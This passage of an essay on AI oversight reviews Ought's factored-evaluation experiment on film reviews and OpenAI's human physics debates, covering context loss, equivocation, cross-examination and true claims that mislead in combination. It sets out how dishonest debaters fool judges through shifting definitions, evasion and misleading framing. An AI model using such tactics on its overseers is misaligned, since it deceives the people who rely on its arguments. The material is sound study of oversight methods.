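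These choices strongly affected the results, as three of Ought's settings for the depth-2 trees show. The numbers of accepted claims below are calculated from the rates Ought reports.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
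| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the median and a 75% threshold, the method gets only two more trees right than it would by rejecting everything. The good results come from using the 1st percentile, which nearly gives each checker a veto. An average depth-2 tree received about 32 judgements, and one very low answer on one step was usually enough to reject the whole argument. This suggests that a few checkers noticed flaws that most of the others missed. Ought also did not keep the number of checkers equal, and a step with many checkers faced a harder test than a step with four because a larger group is more likely to include someone with serious doubts.

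So dividing an argument into steps did not produce questions whose answers people could agree on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the same problem for AI safety research. Existing schemes assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but judging a piece might require deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is covertly pursuing its own goals, and experts may disagree about that. Division can still help if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often they are. Ought's experiment doesn't settle this even for film reviews, because no group of ordinary participants read a whole review and then judged the root claim.

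### What the weakest-link rule demands

A simple calculation, which is not Ought's, shows how hard the weakest-link rule is on true claims. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. Suppose that every step in a tree with a true root claim has the same probability $p$ of passing, and that the steps pass or fail independently. A recall of 0.42 then means that

$$p^{4.2} = 0.42, \qquad p = 0.42^{1/4.2} \approx 0.81.$$

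So the checkers could have passed about 81% of the sound steps and still rejected more than half of the true claims. To accept 90% of the true claims, they would have had to pass 97.5% of those steps.

The share of sound steps that checkers must pass rises quickly with the size of the tree. If they passed 81% of sound steps, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually settle a larger set of claims than depth-2 trees. A depth-5 tree that branched at the same rate would have about 150 steps, and checkers would need to pass 99.4% of sound steps to keep recall at 0.42.

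Real steps are not independent. The same expert wrote all the steps of a tree, and a vague root claim or a careless expert can cause several to fail together. If failures were concentrated in fewer trees as a result, the true pass rate was below 81%.

The rule can also reject a false argument for the wrong reason. Suppose such an argument has one faulty step, and its other steps, 3.2 on average, are sound and each pass 81% of the time. All the sound steps would pass together only about half the time, so the method would reject nearly half of these false arguments even if nobody noticed the fault. Some of the 24 correct rejections at depth 2 may have happened this way. This hardly matters for a one-off decision, but it matters more in training, because the AI system would learn that the wrong part of its argument was at fault.

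### False claims that the checkers accepted

Ought studied the mistakes in detail using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It lists nine false positives at this setting, but its reported precision and accuracy imply eight.

Many of the false claims had a quotation that supported them well until one read the rest of the review. If $S$ is the false claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text of the review, Ought describes the pattern as

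$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

A reasonable person who sees only the quotation leans towards accepting the claim, but would confidently reject it after reading the review. Context loss can therefore mislead a checker who makes no error of reasoning.

One such claim, which Ought simplifies slightly, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". The critic was writing about immature adults in their twenties, but someone who sees only these phrases may well picture teenagers.

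The review contains several signs that the group is older, such as one member being a college graduate. A rebuttal could have quoted that detail, but it isn't decisive, since a group of school pupils might have one older member. Suppose, for illustration, that each such sign lowers the odds of the claim by a quarter. One sign would then lower a probability of 60% to 53%, and it would take ten to bring it below 10%. A reader of the full review picks up these signs without trying, while the rebutter has to fit them into 200 characters. Ought found that a quotation of about 300 characters would have been enough for some other claims, which a slightly larger context budget would allow. In the remaining cases, the relevant evidence was spread through the whole review.

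Some false claims survived because the review contained nothing to quote against them. One concerned a film that China had banned. The root claim was that the critic was glad the film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite the ban. The expert offered four subclaims in support of it:

1. The critic stresses the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
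2. The critic stresses its criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The critic describes the politically charged reception of the film.
4. The critic is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims can be true while the root claim is false. The critic was excited that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history, but none of the subclaims shows that the critic was pleased about the spread of its politics. The checkers overlooked this gap. The rebutter could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and critics do not list opinions they don't hold. One sentence in the rebutter's own words, such as "Nothing here shows that the critic welcomed the political message in particular", might have been enough.

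The checkers who accepted the claim about China could have compared the root claim with the subclaims and noticed that one part had no support. But even a very careful checker had little reason to suspect the claim about the activists, with its quotations about "kids" and "brats".

Ought lists a tree under every cause that contributed substantially to the mistake, so the numbers overlap.

| Cause of a false positive | Trees | Remedies Ought proposes |
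|---|---|---|
| Checkers did not notice that part of a claim lacked support | 8 | Rebuttals that make claims; better instructions and training |
| The step was too complex | 8 | Simpler steps in larger trees; more practice and feedback |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Rebuttals that make claims; training on figurative language |
| The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 | Several reviewers for each root claim before anyone builds a tree |
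| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Quality control for rebuttals |

The two largest causes occur together in seven of the nine trees. Dividing the argument made each step short but not easy, because checkers still had to weigh quotations against rebuttals and pay attention to fine points of wording.

### True claims that the checkers rejected

Ought counts twelve false negatives at the same setting, half of them partly due to ambiguous or indirect evidence. A critic can show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. A reader of those paragraphs gets the right impression, but it is hard to find 200 characters that would give someone else the same impression.

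Ought also gives a paragraph from a review of a film about Ruth, a decent woman who meets one rude or hostile person after another. She deals with a racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a pickup truck belching smoke, and has a stranger in a bar spoil the plot of her new book. Ought comments that no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, though the paragraph as a whole is positive. A quotation short enough for the experiment could cover perhaps one of these incidents, and a checker could not tell from it that the critic liked the film.

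The example is weaker evidence of a fundamental limit than it seems, because the same critic writes plainly a few paragraphs later that the film is worth seeing. An expert who wanted to show that the review was favourable could have quoted that instead. The problem is more serious when the critic never states the point directly.

| Cause of a false negative | Trees | Remedies Ought proposes |
|---|---|---|
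| The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Deeper trees |
| The truth of the root claim was itself ambiguous | 5 | More people to review root claims |
| The expert did not provide clear enough evidence | 3 | More people to review the trees |
| The expert wrote an ambiguous or poorly defined claim | 3 | More people to review the trees |
| The expert made intermediate claims too specific | 3 | More people to review the trees |

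The last cause is easy to avoid once someone notices it. An expert who has read the review may write a subclaim that is true but goes beyond what the quotations support, and the checkers then reject it. If a weaker subclaim would serve the argument just as well, the extra detail puts the whole tree at risk for no benefit.

Ought's remedy for indirect evidence is to use deeper trees. With more subclaims, an expert could go scene by scene through the two paragraphs about the avant-garde film. But under Ought's weakest-link rule, every added step gives the checkers another chance to reject a true claim. If the tree grew from 4.2 steps to 12, checkers would have to pass 93% of its sound steps instead of 81% to accept as many true claims as before. Deeper trees help only if they make the individual steps considerably easier to judge, or if a different rule lets an argument survive the loss of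 one supporting point.

### How much of this was context loss

Mistakes over vague root claims are not context loss, since people who have read a whole review can still disagree about whether it calls a film "progressive". Badly chosen quotations are harder to classify. A checker with the whole review might have found better evidence, but so might a more careful expert limited to the same 200 characters. It seems fair to blame splitting the argument only where no permitted quotation would have been good enough.

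Ought lists the trees under each cause, so readers can see how often each cause occurred without the others. The table gives causes for eleven of the twelve false negatives. Eight of these trees involved a mistake by the expert who built the tree. In two others, the only cause was an ambiguous root claim, and in the remaining one it was indirect evidence.

Three of the false positives were trees with ambiguous or figurative evidence, like that in the activists example. Two of the three also had root claims that weren't necessarily false, and the third had poorly chosen rebuttals. In five other trees, the only problems Ought found were unsupported parts that the checkers missed, overly complex steps, or both. Reading the review would probably have corrected many of those verdicts, but closer attention to the step might have corrected them too.

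Ought judged the causes after the fact, and the numbers are small. Still, they suggest that context loss contributed to many of the mistakes and was rarely the only problem. The activists example shows clearly how unseen text can cancel a quotation. We can't tell from the experiment how often this would happen with well-built arguments and clear claims.

The experiment had no group of ordinary participants who read the whole review before judging the root claim. Ought used the expert's opinion as the comparison instead, but the expert had written the claim and knew what it was meant to say. If readers of the full review had agreed with the expert 95% of the time, most of the checkers' mistakes would be due to the missing text or the way the experts had presented it. If they had agreed only 70% of the time, unclear claims and ordinary misjudgement would explain a large share of the mistakes.

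Researchers can make this comparison more cleanly with AI judges, because a language model can judge the same answer twice without remembering the first attempt. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three models a set of claims, with and without the source text. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The source made a large difference, but every model still made many mistakes when it had the source, and those mistakes weren't due to context loss.

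Kumar and colleagues also give an example much like checker B's. A user asked another AI system the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and its output said that the retrieved passages did not provide enough information. A judge model given only this cautious answer flagged no problems in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them contained a range of prices per square foot. These results are about models, so they don't show how large the effect would be for people, but the same design would work with two groups of human checkers.

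### Limits of the experiment

Ought describes the analysis as exploratory and lists its weaknesses at length. The most serious is the choice of claims. The same expert wrote the root claim and the tree, and was told to pick claims that suited depth-2 trees. The experts were employees who knew what the experiment was for. Because the trees were small, the claims also had to stay close to the text, so the results provide little evidence about conclusions that require longer chains of inference. Choosing claims this way should, if anything, have made the task easier, but the checkers still did only moderately well.

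Ought notes that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If so, the checkers succeeded in rejecting false arguments partly because those arguments were weak. An AI system that trains to win human approval would get much more practice at making false claims convincing than Ought's staff did.

Some checkers may also have known more than the design allowed. Ought had a limited pool of participants, and many judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to schedule people on different trees, excluded judgements from those who reported having seen too much, and never showed one person both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of an argument. Truly isolated checkers would lack any context that still leaked between steps, so the experiment may understate how much context they would lose.

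Ought had set a threshold in advance based on past work, but dropped it because the new set-up was too different. It also adjusted the checkers' instructions slightly while collecting data, though it doubts that this changed the results much. It thought the wide disagreement was a sign that participants found the task unclear, and suggested that a future experiment might begin with arguments about arithmetic. It also planned to have independent people write the root claims, to fix the settings before collecting data, and to let rebutters make their own claims with supporting quotations.

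Evans (2020) announced the findings in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* and expected larger trees, more varied evidence and different instructions to improve them. No follow-up with these improvements seems to have been published. The computer scientist Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. In August 2022, when Ought was building an AI research assistant, its staff recalled that the findings from their early experiments had "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. When an experiment failed, they had found it hard to tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly.

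## Ambiguous terms and shifting definitions

Many of Ought's checkers made mistakes because of text they couldn't see. An argument can also fail through equivocation, when a word changes meaning between steps, even if every checker has good evidence for their own step. OpenAI's debate researchers encountered this problem in 2019, soon after they began settling debates by judging a single claim. They responded by questioning copies of the debaters that did not yet know how the debate would go.

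### How two careful checkers can approve a bad argument

Barnes and colleagues describe a pattern in which someone argues that X is true and X implies Y, so Y is true, but X is ambiguous. On one reading X is true but does not imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. Anyone who keeps to a single reading will reject part of the argument.

In one version of the hospital case, a patient with healthy kidneys takes 400 milligrams twice a day, which is double their daily limit. The system divides its argument between two checkers.

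| Claim | What the checker sees | Sense of "dose" that makes the claim true |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's dose is 400 milligrams. | The chart, which reads "dose: 400 mg" | The amount the patient takes at one time |
| If the patient's dose is 400 milligrams, it is within the limit. | The guide's daily limit for this patient | The patient's total for a day |

Both checkers approve, and neither has been careless, because people normally read an ambiguous word in the sense that fits the text they are given, and the two checkers were given different text.

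Suppose each checker has an independent 0.8 probability of reading "dose" in the sense that supports their claim, and otherwise rejects the claim. Both claims then pass $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time, though no single sense supports both. One person who used the same sense for both claims would always reject at least one.

The figure is this high because the evidence leads each checker to choose the sense of "dose" that makes their claim pass. If checkers took "dose" to mean the amount at one time with the same probability $p$ whichever claim they had, both claims would pass with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

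Adding checkers can make a flawed pair of claims more likely to pass. If five people judge each claim and the majority decides, each claim passes about 94% of the time and the pair passes 89% of the time. If all five must agree, the pair passes only 11% of the time, but a single checker can also reject a sound claim, as under Ought's near-veto rule.

Barnes and colleagues compare the pattern to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and returns to the bold one once the critic has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the fallacy after a type of medieval castle whose inhabitants lived in an open courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked.

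In an ordinary conversation, the same listeners hear both the bold claim and the modest one, and may notice the speaker retreat from one to the other. When the argument is split among several checkers, one sees only the bold claim and another sees only the modest one, so neither can notice the change. Even a system that used "dose" loosely by accident would get the same two approvals.

### The OpenAI physics debates

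Barnes and colleagues had people stand in for AI debaters. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who didn't. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought about concepts but little calculation. One problem was whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

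At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts, and the team planned to compare their accuracy with that of people who saw no arguments or only one explanation. The workers tended to rush, but the debates also failed with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

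The dishonest debater could often avoid the weak part of their case. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant, and added a question of their own to change the subject.

The researchers then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. They chose a high target because, in theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, and a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown that. A high target was also quicker to test, because a few clear failures were enough for the team to go back and revise the rules.

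The new rules focused each debate on one claim at a time. In each round, each debater wrote an argument of two to four claims, at the same time as their opponent. Each argument, including the claim it supported, could be no longer than 250 characters. Each debater then had another 250 characters to object to the opponent's argument, and the opponent could concede or challenge each objection. The next round was about one of the challenged objections. To make the test harder, the rules let the dishonest debater choose which one.

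The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round, which was supposed to cover a very narrow point. The judge could look back at earlier rounds for context, and so was less isolated than the hospital's checkers.

These rules made it harder to change the subject but easier to exploit ambiguity. A debater can hardly define an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and when the debate moves on to one small claim, the text that would clarify its terms is no longer part of the main discussion.

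### The iceberg

The clearest example came from a debate about an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a full tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows.

An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight in water. The air in the iceberg's bubble weighs almost nothing, so losing it barely changes the total displacement, and the tub doesn't overflow. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and the bubble holds 100 litres of air below the waterline. A litre of water weighs a kilogram, so the iceberg has to displace 900 litres.

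| | Ice below the waterline | Air below the waterline | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the air escapes | 800 litres | 100 litres | 900 litres |
| After the air escapes | 900 litres | None | 900 litres |

"The iceberg's displacement increases" is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, because 100 more litres of ice are now under water, but false if it includes the air inside. Water spills only if the total displacement of the ice and air increases. If the honest debater disputes the increase, the dishonest one can claim to have meant only the ice. If the honest debater disputes that an increase would make the water spill, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice and air together.

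The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the volume of ice under water or the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force with which the iceberg presses down, which is slightly smaller because air holds the iceberg up a little. The iceberg also displaces some air. Any of these differences could affect whether a particular statement was right.

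The honest debater could try to explain the trick to the judge. Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence pointing out that the other debater first relied on an increase in the total displacement but now defends only an increase for the ice. Their sentence takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole character allowance, and the judge has to remember two rounds to follow it. They found that such explanations did not work reliably.

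Barnes told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that someone who sees "the iceberg" in only one place easily settles on a reading without realising that it conflicts with the reading somewhere else. Volume and displacement are fairly easy for a judge to grasp, and the researchers expected much worse trouble with less familiar concepts.

### Why judges can't simply penalise ambiguity

Ruling against any debater who says something ambiguous would not work, because it would penalize honest debaters too. The honest debater's answer to the iceberg problem is that the iceberg's displacement stays the same, which is false if "the iceberg" means only the ice. A dishonest opponent could make a similar complaint about almost any statement of 250 characters.

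An honest debater can say what they mean by an ambiguous term without weakening their argument, because there is at least one reading on which every step holds. An equivocator's argument fails if they commit to a single reading, because it relies on different readings at different steps. It is therefore worth asking debaters what they mean, provided they answer before the honest debater chooses which step to attack. After that, the dishonest debater can pick whichever reading makes that step hold.

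If a phrase has only two readings, one early question is enough to settle which is meant. A phrase that leaves ten separate yes-or-no questions open has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ readings, and the words in each clarification may need clarifying too. The judge has to read all of this, so Barnes and colleagues regard ambiguity as fatal only when the debaters can't clear it up within the amount of text the judge can read.

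### When every description is ambiguous

The researchers also give a mathematical version of the problem, in which the debaters argue about a long computation. The state of a computer is everything in its memory at one moment, and each step turns one state into the next. Suppose the computation runs for $2^n$ steps and the dishonest debater reports the wrong final state.

If the judge can read a whole state, the honest debater can win by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues. The dishonest debater has to say what the state was halfway through. If they claim the computation goes from state X to Y and then from Y to Z, but it doesn't lead from X to Z, at least one half contains an error. After $n$ halvings, only one step is left for the judge to check.

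Now suppose a state is larger than anything the judge can read. The debaters can only describe states, and a description has to cover many of them. In $m$ bits of text, a debater can write at most $2^m$ different descriptions. If a state has $s$ bits, there are $2^s$ possible states, so the average number of states per description is at least

$$\frac{2^s}{2^m} = 2^{\,s-m}.$$

With states of a million bits and a judge who can read 10,000 bits, that is $2^{990{,}000}$ states for each description.

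The honest debater can still cope in the first round, when both ends of the computation are fixed. If the computation can also run backwards, exactly one middle state follows from the start and exactly one leads to the false ending. These two states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks for that bit and challenges the half that the answer contradicts.

After another round, the debate may contain only descriptions of the three states X, Y and Z. A vast number of readings of Y may fit some reading of X, and a vast number may fit some reading of Z, even though none fits both. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can choose a reading that makes that half correct. Finding the flaw would take more questions than the debate allows. The iceberg argument worked the same way with only two readings.

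This relates to a theoretical limit on debate. If the judge reads the whole transcript, even perfect players can't take debate beyond PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which Irving and colleagues had shown debate could reach. A computer could find the winner by checking every possible debate one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what came later

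Cross-examination means questioning a copy of a debater as it was when it made a statement, so that it cannot adjust the statement's meaning to suit later parts of the debate. This is practical for AI debaters because a researcher can save or rerun a model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that it can be enough to query the same language model with earlier messages of the debate left out of its input.

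Under the OpenAI rules, a debater picks any earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of whoever wrote the text, taken just after they wrote it, replies in up to 200 characters. The debater can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose one exchange to show the judge in place of an argument, so the judge spends no time on the others.

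Barnes described to Filan a rule under which a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. Travis had argued that a remark's truth depends on the occasion on which someone makes it, and this rule lets debaters go back to that occasion and ask what the author meant.

She had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. But an argument can branch in too many directions for that, especially when an opponent is looking for a question the list doesn't cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested asking an earlier version of the debater instead.

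In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tell which answer will be convenient. There are three cases:

- **The copies usually answer "only the ice".** The honest debater accepts that this displacement increases and attacks the conclusion. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the dishonest debater has now said that they didn't mean the total.
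- **The copies usually answer "ice and air".** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg, in this sense, sinks lower. The air doesn't sink, because it escapes.
- **The copies refuse to answer or reject both options.** The honest debater rewords the question to meet their complaint. If that doesn't help, the honest debater shows the judge a reply as evidence of evasion.

Random answers don't help the dishonest debater either. If each reply is like a coin toss, ten replies will all agree only once in 512 attempts, so the honest debater can almost always find two that contradict each other. Because the judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads, a clear contradiction is enough to decide the debate, even if the judge knows nothing about buoyancy.

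The same method works in a smaller example with numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). They count three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10", counting 5 twice. The honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" with mathematical symbols, and the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, so the second count is wrong. If the copy had included 5, both counts would have been right, but the honest debater could have objected to adding them.

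### From PSPACE to NEXP

With perfect players, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP has a proof that a computer can check, but both the proof and the time needed to check it may be exponentially long. Even a modest problem could have a proof far too long for anyone to write out.

Debaters can still argue about such a proof by answering questions about small parts of it. A single dishonest debater could invent each part to fit the latest question, but separate copies of the debater can't coordinate their answers this way. If their answers conflict, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Otherwise, the answers amount to a fixed text that the opponent can search for mistakes.

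In the computation example, the honest debater treats the answers that copies would give most often for each bit of each state as a written record. The halving method then works again and leads to a single faulty step with few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater sticks to the recorded bits, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If they change a bit, the honest debater asks copies from the start of the debate what that bit is until one contradicts the new value.

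Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras show that with cross-examination, the judge's workload no longer depends on the size of the state, which made every description ambiguous. For a computation of $T$ steps that uses memory $S$, their protocol takes the judge time proportional to $S \log T$ without cross-examination and $\ell \log T$ with it, where $\ell$ is the length of one question for a human. If the memory holds a million bits and a question takes a thousand, cross-examination reduces the judge's work roughly a thousandfold.

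Later theoretical work uses the term for a simpler procedure. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that place. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge has to read just 23 bits, 20 for the gate's location and three for its output and two inputs. But a logic gate's output is either 0 or 1, so the judge has nothing to interpret. The result concerns how little a judge needs to read once every term is precise.

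A reader of Barnes and Christiano suggested something similar for debates in ordinary language. Each debater would write out a detailed argument in advance, and the opponent could quote passages from it. Barnes replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. The dosing argument is short enough, so the system could define "dose" once at the start, where both checkers could see it. Cross-examination is mainly useful for arguments too long to write out.

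### Cross-examining people

The OpenAI team couldn't copy its human debaters, so it needed substitutes for copying. In one, the debaters told each other as much as possible in advance about how they would answer questions. If an answer still surprised one of them, they went back to the round where the statement first appeared, agreed on what it meant, and replayed the debate from there. Once they reached the end without backtracking, each had been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which has much the same effect as a commitment. But a debater who was about to lose could keep backtracking forever, so the method works only with players who want the experiment to succeed.

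The other substitute used teams of two. Suppose Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the latest round, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the entire debate, sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. An answer Bob has changed to suit his current needs should look different from one by someone who doesn't know those needs.

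Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it. Readers pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should challenge even without grounds. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler rule, under which the partner answers the question after seeing the debate up to the original statement. This rewards debaters who write clear notes about their meaning.

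None of this helps if the problem itself is ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano didn't want debates to be decided by definitions of the original question, since they saw such disputes as mostly a side effect of their experimental set-up. They therefore had a separate person, the question-definer, explain the wording of problems without seeing the debate. A debater would have had a motive to prefer one interpretation, but the question-definer didn't know which side it would help. In a real application, the person who asked the question would have to explain the wording, and may not have thought about the different interpretations until a debater raises them.

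Proposals for supervising AI systems use AI debaters, which are easy to copy, so only the experiments need these substitutes. But the human debates therefore tested an approximation of cross-examination that depended partly on the players' goodwill. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples, but their write-up doesn't include judges' accuracy with and without it. In 2021, Barnes told Filan she thought changing the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem.

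No later experiment with human judges seems to have measured this. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (May 2026) recommends cross-examination as used in American competitive debating, where an opponent questions a speaker right after a speech, but reports no trials.

### Evasion, unstable play and limited debaters

A dishonest debater may try to give answers too vague to use against them. Asked whether a claim C is true, a copy of the debater might reply that C is badly framed and isn't really true or false. Barnes and colleagues respond that the dishonest debater then can't rely on C, because the honest debater can show the judge that reply. To support a conclusion, a debater eventually has to say something specific. The researchers still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat their method.

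An opponent who can choose among repeated answers can also hurt an honest debater. Suppose the honest debater's copies misread a question and give a stray answer 5% of the time. An opponent who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer to show the judge. The opponent could improve the odds by asking about obscure points, on which even honest copies may disagree. Showing the judge how often each answer came up would probably be safer.

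The honest debater also needs to know how the dishonest one would answer questions there is no time to ask. Barnes and colleagues assume that it does, because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader objected that two copies could think about different things and so end up knowing different things. One reply was that the debaters could share their internal calculations as well as their training, though it was uncertain how well this would work.

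Training with such close copies may be unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its answers are unpredictable to its opponent but consistent across its own copies, and all of them are the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move and can't agree on one in secret. If a team settles on rock, the other team will know and play paper, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the debate game has no equilibrium, meaning that at least one side would always gain by changing its strategy.

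*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a mathematical model of cross-examination to show that a debater can convey information the verdict doesn't require by choosing among sufficiently accurate reports.

Finally, questioning a debater can't reveal what it doesn't know. The NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose two debaters with ordinary limits argue about whether a huge number is prime, and both know that it isn't. The dishonest debater picks a smaller number X and claims that the huge number has no prime factor below X and none above it. These claims are unambiguous, and all the copies will answer consistently. But neither debater knows the factors, so the honest one can't tell which claim to challenge.

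Barnes and Christiano offer this only as a simple illustration and don't expect that particular argument to defeat debate. However, they were able to construct arguments with similarly hidden flaws for all the physics problems they were studying. They concluded that if debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, judges can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which have proofs short enough for a debater to write out and for a judge to verify, possibly by checking parts at random. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by covering only computations that the honest debater can carry out in full.

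## Faults that lie between claims

An argument can be wrong even when its terms are clear and its checkers are well informed. Its conclusion also depends on how the claims fit together, which a checker judging a single claim does not examine.

### True claims that mislead together

Suppose the hospital's AI system has to choose between two drugs, X and Y, and recommends Y as the safer one. It offers two claims:

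1. Drug X caused 20 serious reactions at this hospital last year.
2. Drug Y caused five.

The two claims are that 20 patients had serious reactions to drug X and that 5 had serious reactions to drug Y. Both are true and self-contained, since checkers with all the hospital's records would still accept them. But 4,000 patients took X and only 100 took Y, so the rate of serious reactions was 0.5% for X and 5% for Y. The system has recommended Y, which is ten times as risky.

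In physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made true claims that, within that framework, led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a framework than when they presented their own case. This is one reason the 2019 rules had both debaters write an argument at the same time.

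Deciding a debate by its last claim makes the trick more effective. The honest debater must choose one claim to dispute and loses either way, because both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "meta-debate" question to each argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" An honest debater who accepts all the claims can move the debate to this question and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion. In the drug case, the next round could be about how many patients took each drug, which a checker can look up. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to an argument's overall structure, and the new question gave debaters a set place to raise them.

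The checker who answers this question sees several claims at once, which undoes the division of labour only within that round. The checker needs the main question, the rival answers and the few claims offered in that round, and can assume the claims are true without seeing the evidence for them.

If every step of a tree is logically valid and every leaf claim is true, the root claim must be true, even if nobody has seen the whole tree. Few everyday arguments meet this standard. A chain of five steps, each with a 10% chance of failing, could fail up to half the time.

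Context loss can also affect the meta-debate question. A checker who sees only "20 reactions" and "five reactions" may well agree that Y is safer, but would change their mind if they saw the numbers of patients. The honest debater has to know that those numbers matter and bring them up. Ought's trees had a similar step for the root claim, but the checkers still passed the claim about the banned film.

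Experiments with language models suggest that a checker who sees the whole text can still miss faults between claims. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes a test that puts true statements in a misleading order, so that a reader infers the wrong cause for an event. Some automatic judges split each text into single facts, while others read it whole. All scored below 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation of honest from deceptive texts scores 100%. The proposed remedy is to check the order of events as well as the facts. Like the meta-debate question, this checks the relation between claims separately.

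The number of true facts a checker sees is also a poor guide to whether those facts mislead. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines which facts survive a discussion among language models. Results that kept more facts were misleading less often, but the correlations were only −0.26 for ethics material and −0.31 for news. Losing a caveat or counterevidence could make the rest misleading even when much of the content remained.

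### Claims that depend on each other

A patient who takes several drugs develops a rash. The system proposes continuing two of them, X and Y, so it needs to show that X didn't cause the rash and that Y didn't either. Two checkers each judge one of these claims, and each correctly gives it a 70% chance of being true. The doctor wants to know how likely it is that both are true.

Suppose the rash has a single cause, with a 30% chance that it is X, a 30% chance that it is Y and a 40% chance that it is something else. The claims that it is not X and that it is not Y are each 70% likely to be true, but there is only a 40% chance that both are true. Now suppose the two claims are that the patient's kidneys are healthy and that their liver is healthy, and that the only suspected disease would damage both organs. If there is a 30% chance that the patient has this disease, each claim is again 70%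 likely to be true, but the chance that both are true is now 70%.

For any two claims $A$ and $B$ with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

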